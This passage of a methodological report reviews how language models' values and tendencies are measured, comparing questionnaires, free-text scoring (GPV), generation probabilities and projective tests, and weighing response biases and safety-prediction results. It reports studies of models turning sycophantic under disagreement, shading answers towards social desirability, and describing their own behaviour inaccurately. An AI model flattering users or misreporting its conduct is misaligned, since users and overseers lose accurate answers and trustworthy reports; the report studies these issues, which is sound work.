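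The paper doesn't explain its choice of pairs, which also affects the comparison. The LVI includes independence, which is at least as close to self-direction as Hofstede's individualism is. The correlation between independence and self-direction is .75 in ValueBench and .55 in GPV. Schwartz's universalism covers the protection of nature, so it should correlate with the LVI's concern for the environment, but the correlation is .18 in ValueBench and −.04 in GPV (own calculations, again without Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for ValueBench). GPV still does better overall, but its lead is smaller than the averages of .57 and −.01 suggest.

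### Can a questionnaire reproduce the circle?

Questionnaires may still work for language models, despite the results so far. Rozen and colleagues obtained a pattern close to the human one from the 57-item PVQ. They asked whether a model can answer like a coherent person, and whether many conversations with it can resemble a population.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as a subject. Ye and colleagues had 17 subjects, each a different model answering as itself. Rozen and colleagues studied six models separately, running each one 300 times per prompt and treating every run as a subject. Their correlations therefore show which values rise and fall together across runs of the same model. They compared these correlations with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

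There were five prompts. The basic one contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Three told the model to answer as someone with a particular name, as a person of a given age, gender, job and hobby, or as a character the model had invented. The fifth, the "Value Anchor", told it to answer as a person who holds a certain value, with descriptions such as "obeying all rules and laws". These descriptions came from a different questionnaire, so they didn't repeat the PVQ's items.

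For each model and prompt, Rozen and colleagues drew a map of the 19 values, rotated it to match the human map as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances between corresponding points. A sum of 0 would mean a perfect match. The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic | Invented character | Value Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .88 | .28 | .74 | .22 | .22 |
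| Gemini Pro | .69 | .57 | .75 | .28 | .11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .57 | .57 | .47 | .58 | .16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .44 | .44 | .22 | .40 | .10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .82 | .12 | .16 | .32 | .11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .64 | .19 | .15 | .25 | .17 |

The basic prompt, the closest to Ye and colleagues' self-report, fits poorly for every model. Its 300 runs either hardly differed or contained contradictory answers about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model without further instructions can't be treated as an individual with coherent priorities. The Value Anchor prompt fits best, or ties for best, in five of the six models.

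The anchor works because it also changes the scores of values it doesn't name. On average, the named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and values on the far side scored low. In most models, the scores followed a smooth wave around the circle. For instance, a model told to answer as someone who obeys all rules also tends to give tradition a high score and stimulation a low one, although the prompt mentions neither.

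Presenting all 57 items at once may have helped the models keep their answers consistent. But when Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models one item at a time, the Value Anchor still fitted best, at .18 for the smaller model and .14 for the larger.

A questionnaire can therefore yield the value circle if the subjects differ in their priorities. The 17 models may have differed too little, and most of the variation in their self-reports may have come from how high they rated everything. If so, response bias would only partly explain why the self-report failed. Running GPV on free text from Rozen and colleagues' simulated people would be a fairer comparison, because both tools would then be measuring subjects whose values are known to differ.

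However, the Value Anchor doesn't show what a model values by default, because the researchers supplied the values and the model filled in what usually goes with them. It may have learned these associations from human writing, just as ValueLlama may have learned them in training. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found similar knowledge inside models. It identified directions in a model's internal activity that are active both when the model expresses a value unprompted and when it is prompted to do so. When plotted, these shared directions for Schwartz's ten values clustered in line with his higher-order groups. The differences between prompted and unprompted expression didn't form a circle.

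### Do newer models give the same results?

Newer models may also differ too little for a comparison across them to work well. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions from the World Values Survey to place 106 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, on Schwartz's ten values. The models grouped closely together at the edge of the range of human profiles. Adding more such models to a study like Ye and colleagues' would raise the number of subjects but might not add much variety in their values.

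*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later study to the three-way comparison. It covers 35 configurations of openly available models and improves on the earlier design by using the same situations for every method. A model first rates possible responses to a situation one at a time, then chooses between pairs of them, and finally writes its own answer without seeing the options. GPV's procedure, with ValueLlama as the rater, turns the results of all three methods into scores on Schwartz's values.

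For example, GLM-4.7, a recent Chinese model, gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When the model had to choose between pairs of responses, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The answer that GLM-4.7 wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Among the 17 configurations with complete data, the value rankings from ratings and choices had a median correlation of .73. The median was .50 between choices and free answers, and .43 between ratings and free answers. All three methods used the same situations and the same scoring model, ValueLlama, so differences in either can't explain these gaps. Models appear to express somewhat different values in their own answers than in the responses they approve of. Scoring errors could also lower the correlations, because ValueLlama scored different texts for each method.

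Agreement almost disappears when the models' free text is compared with a conventional questionnaire. Chetvergov and colleagues also gave the models the 40-item PVQ. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of only .04 between those answers and the values in the same model's free text, based on 14 results. This supports Ye and colleagues' view that a questionnaire is a poor guide to what a model writes, though it doesn't show whether the questionnaire or the free text is the better measure of the model's values.

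The study also found that GPV gave only 53.1% of the free answers a score on any of the ten values. Chetvergov and colleagues had decided in advance to require at least 80% coverage in each of their four collections of situations. No configuration met this standard, so they treat the correlations with free text as exploratory. Ye and colleagues avoided much of the coverage problem by having GPT-4o write questions for each value, but scores from such questions may not match what the same models express in ordinary use.

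## Which response biases does each way of measuring bring in?

Ye and colleagues blame response bias for the poor results of questionnaires on language models, and they list reducing it as an advantage of GPV. But response bias takes several forms, and a method may reduce one without reducing the others. Free text also has biases that questionnaires don't.

### Agreeing with everything

If a model gives the same high rating to nearly every item, the most obvious explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. People may acquiesce because they are reluctant to contradict whoever wrote the questions. Models could have learned the tendency from human writing.

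Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts. The models first chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Braun then asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no question between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent second option. Four of the five models also answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" more often than they had chosen the second option, although "no" now corresponded to the first option. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", not towards agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

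The published counts instead suggest that four of the five models lean mildly towards "yes". A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the two questions together should be "yes". In English, the share is 49% for GPT-4o but between 60% and 65% for the other four models (own calculation). Braun's baseline may explain the discrepancy. In the original choice, the option that later became "yes" always came first, and Llama-3.1-8B picked it 86% of the time (own calculation). If models favoured that option because of its position, switching to yes-or-no questions would look like a shift towards "no".

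The legal questions had right answers, so the lean may be stronger or weaker for questions about values. The same check doesn't work for the PVQ, because all its items describe someone who considers something important.

### Giving the desirable answer

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, so a chatbot's answers may resemble those of a person trying to make a good impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far nine models can move their answers in this direction. They invented 50 people with known scores on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. Each model answered as each person twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the size of the bias is

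d = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts,

with the sign set so that a positive result means a move towards the desirable end. If the scores rise by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 2. With a standard deviation of 1, it is only 0.5. A large d can therefore mean that the shifts were big or that they were very uniform.

The shifts were consistently large on ordinary rating scales. Okada and colleagues also arranged 60 of the statements in 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair was more accurate, and by how much. The two statements described different traits, but their desirability differed by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. This format made the shifts much smaller, and the scores still largely matched the profiles of the invented people.

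The experiment shows how easily a model can fake its answers when told to, but not how much it does so by default. If its "honest" answers are already flattering, telling it to impress will change them little, so d will be small. Matched pairs would also be harder to write for values. Asking for a choice suits values well because their relative priority matters, but a statement about helping friends usually sounds better than one about controlling people, even with careful wording.

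### Choosing by position

Models' choices also depend on where an option appears in the list. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether the label, such as "A", or the position itself causes this effect, and about whether models choose early or late options more often.

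In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale shifted Phi-3-mini's average answer by about 0.20 on a normalised scale, towards the later options. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the shift equals one point on the PVQ's six-point scale (own calculation). Phi-3-mini is a small model, and larger ones may be steadier. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that reversing a scale, or asking for words instead of numbers, often changes a model's answers by more than human cultures differ from each other.

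The usual remedy for position bias is to present the options in different orders and average the answers. This works if position only shifts the answer up or down. But a model that always picks the first option will average 3.5 on every PVQ item, like someone who is lukewarm about everything. The difference between the two orders is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

### Wording and refusal

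Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten survey questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. The questions stayed the same, but the instructions before them came in 30 versions, with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. In a separate test, each model answered ten times under one version. For each model and question, the researchers calculated

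noise-to-signal ratio = (s(repeats) + s(wording)) / s(models),

where s is a standard deviation: across repeated answers, across the 30 versions, and across the average answers of different models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the typical difference between models. This happened for 49 of the 117 pairs with valid answers, including six of GPT-4o's ten. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as the distance between some countries, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

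Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if its sources are independent. For standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.8 and a spread of 1 between models, adding gives a ratio of 1.1, while the usual formula for independent errors gives √(0.3² + 0.8²) = 0.85. Both figures apply to a single administration, and averaging over many wordings would reduce the noise. The ratio is still a useful warning against describing a model's values from one prompt.

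Two models couldn't be placed on the map because they refused too many questions. Llama-3.1-8B never answered whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and AceGPT-7B declined to answer about national pride. These gaps aren't random, so a profile based only on the remaining questions would leave out the most contentious subjects, on which models may well differ most.

### Do questionnaire scores carry over to everyday answers?

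In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Woojung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University tested whether a model's questionnaire scores match the answers it tends to give users. They used eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Each model completed two versions of the PVQ and two Big Five questionnaires, with the answer scale in both orders.

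The generation-probability profiles used tagged, ready-made responses to 104 real queries, taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. The score for a value is

score = average over queries of [average log P over the responses tagged with the value],

where P is the probability that the model would write that exact response to the query. The table shows how closely the different rankings of values or traits agree.

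| Rankings compared | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item PVQ and 21-item PVQ | .74 | .42 to .94 |
| Generation and 40-item PVQ | .31 | −.08 to .72 |
| Generation and 21-item PVQ | .28 | −.11 to .64 |
| Long and short Big Five questionnaires | .77 | .21 to 1.00 |
| Generation and long Big Five | .26 | −.50 to .90 |
| Generation and short Big Five | .11 | −.80 to .90 |

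The two PVQs agree much better with each other (.74) than either does with generation (averages of .31 and .28). This is partly because the 21-item version derives from the 40-item one and has the same kind of items and answers. Two quite different methods would rarely agree so closely. The agreement with generation is too low to infer a model's everyday priorities from its questionnaire. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in generation than on the 40-item PVQ. The change for power would be expected if models understate it when asked directly.

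Low agreement would mean little if people's questionnaire answers were also unrelated to the responses they identify with. Song and colleagues checked this with the people whose ratings had produced the tags. They estimated the links between values and responses from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, who identified more with responses that matched their questionnaire profiles.

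The scoring formula may account for some of the gap in models. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long response is usually less probable than a short one, whatever values it expresses. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with an adjustment for length, and the gap remained significant. The formula also compares responses to different queries. If benevolence mostly comes up in replies to simple requests and power in replies to complicated family disputes, the simple replies will be easier to predict, which raises the score for benevolence even if the model has no preference for it. Subtracting the average for all five responses to the same query would remove this effect.

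### Recognising what a question measures

On the 40-item PVQ, a model tends to give similar scores to items that measure the same value. The value an item measures accounts for 53% of the variation in item scores, compared with 23% when the labels are shuffled at random. In the generation scores, it accounts for about 4%, which is no more than chance. People's ratings of the same responses show a weak pattern, with value accounting for 8% of the variation, compared with 2% by chance.

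Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what each item is about. A Big Five item about having "a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness, while one of the everyday queries related to that trait is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. The researchers gave seven of the models each text and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the text measured it. The models' F1 scores averaged .69 for the 40-item PVQ and .09 for the everyday responses.

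The second figure is about as low as a score can get without deliberate effort, since answering "yes" every time would score about .10 on the value tags (own calculation). Hidden cues may be only part of the reason. A tag means that people who hold a value identified somewhat more with a response, which can happen even if nothing in the text expresses the value.

The team tested the explanation directly by rewriting every item in the 40-item PVQ and the longer Big Five questionnaire, 84 in total, to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

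| | PVQ, original | PVQ, rewritten | Big Five, original | Big Five, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well models recognise the value or trait (F1) | .70 | .63 | .85 | .68 |
| Variation in item scores that it explains | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |

Consistency on the Big Five fell in all eight models (p = .004). On the PVQ it fell in only five, and the overall drop could be due to chance (p = .078). The PVQ was also the weaker test, because models still recognised most of the values after the rewriting. For values, then, the explanation is plausible but unproven. The rewritten items may also be worse measures, since keeping a conversation going is only one way of being talkative. Giving these items to people would help separate the two explanations. If people's answers stayed consistent while the models' did not, the missing cues would be the more likely cause.

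Training models to follow instructions appears to strengthen the effect. The researchers compared four models with their base versions, which had not had this training. On the original PVQ, the variation explained rose from 42% in the base versions to 61% after training. On the rewritten items, it stayed at about 45%. The effect of training was smaller for the rewritten items in all four pairs, but with so few pairs, even a difference in the same direction every time gives p = .0625.

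### Playing a man, a pensioner or a conservative

Researchers often tell a model to answer as a member of some group. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight such personas and compared the changes in the models' value profiles with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. In the next table, 1 means the model's profile moved in the same direction as the human group's, 0 means the directions were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite.

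| Persona | 40-item PVQ | 21-item PVQ | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | .42 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .13 | .62 |
| Aged 20–39 | .95 | .60 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .82 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | .69 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .78 | .65 |
| No university education | .53 | .71 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | −.42 | .35 |
| Average | .60 | .47 | −.03 |

On the questionnaires, the models mostly shifted in the right direction but too far. Relative to the spread of values in each profile, the shifts were at least three times as large as the human differences, which suggests caricature. In generated text, the average shift was close to zero, and the researchers conclude that personas don't reproduce human patterns there.

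In the generation column, however, each pair of personas has one negative figure and one positive figure, often of nearly the same size. This would happen if every persona moved the profile in roughly the same direction, for instance because any instruction to play a role changes how a model writes. Men and women differ from the average in opposite directions, so a common shift would be in the same direction as one group's difference and opposite to the other's. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one, instead of comparing each with the model's normal profile, would cancel the common shift and show whether any real difference remains.

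All of the generation results come from one dataset and use responses that the models didn't write. When the researchers had each model write ten answers to every query, the most probable ready-made response typically ranked fourth among the 15. The ready-made responses are therefore plausible, but a model might express other values when writing freely. The study is strong evidence against relying on questionnaires alone, but it doesn't test whether GPV's scores from free text are better.

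### Questions that suggest an answer

GPV gives the subject no options to choose from, so option order can't affect the answer. But when researchers elicit the text with questions, the wording of those questions can. GPT-4o wrote the questions for Ye and colleagues, and one of them, meant to measure loyalty, concerns a close friend who is "being unfairly criticized at work". Because the question says the criticism is unfair, a model that defends the friend may care about justice more than loyalty. Another question, on the preference for order, presents a detailed plan as a way "to ensure everything runs smoothly" but mentions no such benefit for the more flexible alternative.

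A researcher could write each dilemma twice, with the slant reversed, as survey designers reverse the order of options. If a model recommends planning only when the question praises it, the answer is weak evidence of how much the model values order.

GPT-4o was also told to avoid questions that a model might refuse on the grounds that it is an AI. This worked well, since GPV has scores for all 17 models, including the two that gave almost no usable answers to the PVQ. But the rule may steer the questions away from sensitive subjects. A polite refusal can also contain sentences that sound like statements of values. If a model declines to discuss abortion and says it respects people of all beliefs, the rater may count that as support for universalism.

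### The assistant's voice and the blogger's audience

Chatbots share a balanced, considerate and responsible style. On some values, GPV gives all 17 models almost the same score. Responsibility ranges from .89 to .99, long-term orientation from .93 to .98, and closed-mindedness from −1.00 to −.96. The models may share these priorities, or they may have learned to sound as if they did. The distinction hardly matters to a user who only wants to know what a chatbot will write, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the same model will do when it is carrying out a task instead of giving advice.

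The closed-mindedness scores are a particular problem for the claim that GPV reduces bias, because on this value free text makes the models look better than the questionnaire does. On the questionnaire, 16 models scored between .17 and .67 out of a maximum of 1, so most models' answers indicated some closed-mindedness. Their GPV scores show almost complete rejection of it. The word is a criticism, so few people or chatbots would write in favour of it.

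Human authors also write for an audience. A blog is largely an account that people give of themselves, although Ye and colleagues write that GPV captures authentic behaviour. Their paper's example of a perception about equal rights would fit just as well in a questionnaire. The advantage of existing text is that its author doesn't know a researcher will measure it, which removes any wish to please the researcher but not the wish to impress readers.

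Bloggers can also leave things out. A man who cares a lot about money may never write about it because he knows it would sound bad. GPV would then not measure how much he values power, or would measure it from a few stray remarks. Comparing people's blogs with their private diaries would show how much the audience changes the scores.

### More support than opposition

About 80% of the scored pairs of a perception and a value express support, both for the bloggers and for the language models (own calculation). Some lean toward support is reasonable, since people regard most values as desirable, but it has the same effect as acquiescence if some subjects lean more than others. A cheerful blogger who enjoys her job and her holidays will score higher on most values than a grumpy one with the same priorities.

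Ye and colleagues centred the questionnaire and ValueBench scores to remove such differences, but not the GPV scores. They argue that GPV already standardises the data because an external rater scores everyone. A shared rater applies one standard to all subjects, whereas people filling in a questionnaire may each have their own idea of "very much like me". But a shared rater can't remove differences in how positively the subjects write.

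In the published scores, general positivity varies less across models under GPV than under the questionnaire, but it may still affect GPV's scores. Averaged over Schwartz's ten values, the questionnaire scores run from .60 for GPT-4 Turbo to .84 for Qwen1.5-14B, a range of 29% of the scale. GPV's averages run from .37 for Llama-2-7B to .60 for Qwen1.5-1.8B, or 11% of its scale. The two sets of averages hardly correlate across the 15 models that have both (.08; all own calculations), so GPV doesn't simply reproduce the questionnaire's bias. But GPV's highest average belongs to a small, weak model, which may be writing favourably about everything.

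GPV therefore reduces response bias from the order of options and from unusable answers, as claimed, and partly reduces bias from a tendency to agree with statements in general. The evidence doesn't suggest that it handles socially desirable answers better than a questionnaire does, and centring can't correct for them either.

### Inkblots for chatbots

Projective tests are an older attempt to keep people's wish to look good from affecting their answers. A psychologist shows someone an ambiguous picture and interprets the story they tell about it, on the theory that people reveal themselves when they can't see what the test is for. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models playing characters. It uses newly created scenes, inkblots and sentence beginnings, so that the models can't have seen them in training. One language model responds in character, another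 turns the responses into clinical scores, and a third step converts the scores into a diagnosis. The system measures personality and mental-health risks, not values, but it shares GPV's problem of drawing conclusions from free text.

To test for desirable answers, the researchers told the characters that they were in a job interview or in confidential counselling. They then measured the share of changed scores that moved in the same direction, where 50% means no overall direction. On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 71% of the changes in the job interview and 88% in counselling were towards fewer such thoughts. The counselling result is surprising because the instructions asked for honesty, which tends to make people report more distress. With GenPT, changes on the same subject were more mixed in five of the six combinations of setting and interpreting model, with 50% to 60% moving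 in the same direction.

However, a test that gave random results would also produce changes in both directions. GenPT's ratings of suicide risk agreed with its own ratings under neutral instructions about as well as chance would predict, or worse, with kappas from −.42 to .05, compared with .67 and .79 for the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the small number of ratings, one for each of 15 characters. With so few ratings, we can't tell whether GenPT removes the bias or is too noisy to reveal it.

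The accuracy results are no clearer. GenPT matched the known suicide risk level of one to six of the 15 characters, depending on which model did the interpreting, and the questionnaire matched three (own calculation). The questionnaire did better on personality. A projective test of values might still be worth trying, since asking for stories about ambiguous pictures would suggest an answer less strongly than GPT-4o's dilemmas do. Researchers would first have to show that two sets of pictures give the same subject similar scores.

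The table below shows which response biases each of the main ways of measuring values brings in. Entries marked "likely" are inferred from how the method works and have not been tested directly.

| Method | Agreement or general positivity | Desirable answers | Order and wording | Refusals and gaps | Further bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Strong in some models; centring removes most of it | Strong | Both matter | Some models or items have no score | Models recognise what an item measures |
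| Matched pairs of statements | Avoided, since the subject must compare | Much weaker for personality; untested for values | Both likely matter | Likely similar to self-report | Values are hard to match for desirability |
| ValueBench | Lean towards "yes" | Likely strong | Wording likely matters; no options | Likely few | Good advice may not reflect the model's own priorities |
| Generation-probability profile | Avoided, since nobody asks for agreement | Likely weaker, because cues are less obvious | No options; wording likely matters less | None | Length of responses and choice of queries |
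| GPV, elicited text | Weaker than in self-report, but uncentred | Strong on some values | No options; questions can suggest an answer | Few refusals; some answers yield no score | Shared assistant style |
| GPV, existing text | About 80% support | Likely depends on the audience | No questions | Values the author never mentions | Author's choice of subjects |

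## Which measures predict what a language model does?

A biased score can still be useful if it predicts behaviour. If models that score higher on benevolence also give fewer harmful answers, a developer can use the scores to choose between models, even if every score is too high. Ye and colleagues tested whether value scores could predict which of two language models is safer. They report that GPV predicts safety better than self-report or ValueBench does.

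### From value scores to safety

The safety scores come from the red-teaming test SALAD-Bench. For each model, a program calculates a predicted safety

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the model's score on one value and each w is a weight. The program learns the weights from pairs of models whose safety scores it knows. It converts the difference in s between two models into the probability that one is safer than the other, with the formula that VALUEFLOW uses for pairs of texts.

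The example below uses the published weights for Hofstede's six dimensions. The value scores come from GPT-4o's dilemmas, not from the safety test, so the example only illustrates the method. The predicted safety is this report's own calculation.

| Dimension | Weight | GPT-4 Turbo | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term orientation | .80 | .97 | .97 |
| Indulgence | .36 | −.13 | −1.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | .19 | .34 | .39 |
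| Masculinity | −.46 | −.64 | .71 |
| Power distance (acceptance of unequal power) | −.81 | −.02 | .30 |
| Individualism | −.84 | −.06 | −.33 |
| Predicted safety | | 1.15 | 0.20 |

The difference of 0.95 gives a 72% probability that GPT-4 Turbo is the safer model.

Ye and colleagues interpret the weights as showing which values make a model safer, and suggest that developers could use them to guide training. But even a large weight does little to separate models that score about the same on that value. On GPT-4o's dilemmas, all 17 models score almost the same on long-term orientation, so it can change the gap between two models by at most 0.04, compared with about 1.0 for power distance (own calculation). The scores may have varied more on the prompts used in the safety test.

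The team randomly split the 17 models 30 times, each time using nine to learn the weights, four to decide when to stop training, and four for testing. The four test models form six pairs, and guessing would get three of them right on average. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Tool | Average accuracy | Spread across the 30 splits | Correct pairs out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56.7% | ±26.0 | 3.4 |
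| ValueBench | 67.8% | ±20.6 | 4.1 |
| GPV | 85.6% | ±14.1 | 5.1 |

### How much does the safety test show?

GPV's lead over ValueBench amounts to about one pair in six. The spreads are wide because a single pair changes the score by 17 percentage points, and one misplaced model can make three pairs wrong. Averaging over 30 splits reduces this variation, but the splits reuse the same 17 models, each of which appears in a test set about seven times (own calculation). The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on other models.

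The pairs are also easier to tell apart than random ones. The team sorted the models into four groups by safety and sampled from every group, so a test set usually contains one model from each, and the classifier rarely has to separate two models that are about equally safe.

GPV's 85.6% is the best of 15 results, one for each combination of the four value systems, and comes from Hofstede's dimensions alone. Schwartz's ten values alone give 73%, as do all four systems together, and the questionnaire on cognitive closure gives 57%. Picking the best result after seeing all 15 probably makes GPV look more accurate than it would be on new models.

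This doesn't explain why GPV beat the other tools, though, because their figures are also their best results. GPV's 15 combinations average 71%, and 11 of them beat ValueBench's best (own calculations). GPV's advantage in this test is therefore fairly consistent, but much smaller than in the headline figures.

The classifier can also learn patterns that are pure chance. With only nine models, ten values are enough to exactly reproduce almost any safety ranking, even if the values are unrelated to safety. This may be why adding Schwartz's values to Hofstede's dimensions lowers the accuracy from 86% to 76%.

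Missing answers put self-report at a disadvantage because the team replaced them with 0, the midpoint of the scale. Vicuna-7B gave no usable answers to three of the questionnaires and scored exactly at the midpoint on every dimension of the fourth. All its scores are therefore 0, and its predicted safety is also 0 regardless of the weights used.

The most serious problem is that GPV scored answers of the same kind as those that determine the safety scores, while the other tools used questions unrelated to harmful requests. For this test, the models answered 100 prompts drawn at random from SALAD-Bench's own data instead of GPT-4o's dilemmas. This is a bit like predicting students' exam grades from a sample of their exam answers and comparing the result with a prediction from a questionnaire about their study habits.

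If a model refuses to explain how to hurt someone and says that it wants to keep people safe, GPV will probably record support for security or benevolence. A model that gives the instructions will get different scores. The value scores may therefore reflect little more than how often a model refuses. One could check this by counting the refusals among the same 100 answers and testing how well that count predicts the safety scores. If the count predicted them as well as GPV does, the values would add nothing to the prediction.

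The result still shows that GPV can reduce a hundred answers to six numbers and keep much of the information about how safe they are. It also supports Ye and colleagues' argument for measuring a model's values separately in each context. But a developer who has the answers can judge their safety directly. Value scores would be more useful if scores from harmless text predicted how safely a model answers other prompts. The team already had GPV scores from GPT-4o's dilemmas for the same 17 models, so they could have tested this, but they don't report doing so. Their later paper on GPLA uses the safety test to compare value systems.

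### Do models describe their own behaviour accurately?

Questionnaires did little better than guessing in the safety test, but poor results were likely because items about tradition or hedonism have no obvious link to harmful requests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave self-report a much fairer test, using 300 items written about things that chatbots visibly do, such as flattering users, refusing requests and adding disclaimers. One item reads: "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

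Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Contreras grouped 100 of the items into five tendencies, which are closer to personality traits than to values: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (keeping to the task and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence), and verbosity (adding unrequested material). The models' answers to the items within each tendency were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93.

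He then gave each of the 25 models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, producing 2,500 answers. Three language models judged all the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the models. The middle column estimates what the correlations in the first column would be if the ratings contained no random error.

| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Same, corrected for random error | Human ratings and model judges |
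|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | – | .51 |

People and model judges agree moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' self-descriptions barely match people's ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness because its human ratings are the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded.

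With 25 models, no single correlation is precise. Even the correlation of .40 for verbosity has a 95% confidence interval from −.18 to .70. The average correlation is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Correcting the upper limit for random error in the human ratings raises it to only about .27 (own calculation), so a strong overall link is unlikely on prompts like these.

Models that call themselves verbose don't write noticeably longer answers, even though verbosity might be easier to report accurately than other traits because it is easy to observe and carries little moral weight. Their self-reports correlate at only .12 with word count, but at .35 with how often they offer further help. They seem to be reporting how much they add without being asked, which can be a single sentence.

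The choice of judge also matters. Self-reported responsiveness correlates at .53 with model judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. The difference is just significant (p = .04), uncorrected for multiple comparisons. If the difference holds up, a researcher who checked self-reports only against a language model's ratings could conclude that they predict behavior when human ratings would not support that conclusion. The same could happen with a text measure such as GPV, so human ratings are the safer standard.

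Contreras concludes that the gap comes from self-report itself, not from using questionnaires written for people. The results fit this explanation, but the rating format could also be responsible. When he had models choose a response to a described situation, which is still self-report, their ranking was unrelated to their ranking on rating items about the same subjects (average correlation −.07). Song and colleagues found a similar gap for values when they compared the PVQ with everyday answers.

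### When do self-reports predict choices?

Self-reports may predict behaviour better if the questions are about that exact behaviour. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific behaviour, while the intention to do a particular thing correlates at about .47 with doing it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of 11 language models.

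The model completes four tasks. In a card game, it is told that some cards carry penalties and decides how many to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after someone disagrees. In a test of honesty, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence before and after reviewing its answer. In a test of implicit bias, it sorts words, which can reveal stereotyped associations.

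Before each task, Kocielnik and colleagues had the model rate statements about a specific policy for that task, such as playing cautiously or going for larger gains. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 runs for each model and task. They then tested whether a model's behaviour was closer to a policy in the runs where it endorsed that policy more strongly. Contreras instead asked whether models can be told apart by their self-reports.

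| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk in the card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Within a single conversation, specific questions predicted a model's behavior about as well as they predict people's. The average correlation was .40 across the three tasks other than the implicit bias task. On those three tasks, a Big Five questionnaire given in the same way reached a correlation of no more than .07.

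But a model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input, and it may act in line with them. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. The models' answers to the questionnaire stayed fairly similar (.59), but their behaviour in the task was unrelated to their behaviour when the questionnaire came first (−.02). The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. Users don't normally begin a chat with a questionnaire, so the figures for separate conversations are the relevant ones for ordinary use.

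Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations, at .65 and .66. Telling the models to play one of 30 characters didn't help the other nine. It generally made their self-reports more stable, but it raised the correlation for sycophancy to only .09 and lowered the correlation for honesty from .53 to .38.

Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative result for implicit bias to mean that models reporting a stronger intention to avoid bias actually show more of it, and they compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. But the scoring could produce the same result without any such effect. Behaviour is scored as positive when it follows the policy in the questionnaire, so the score for the same behaviour changes sign when the policy is reversed.

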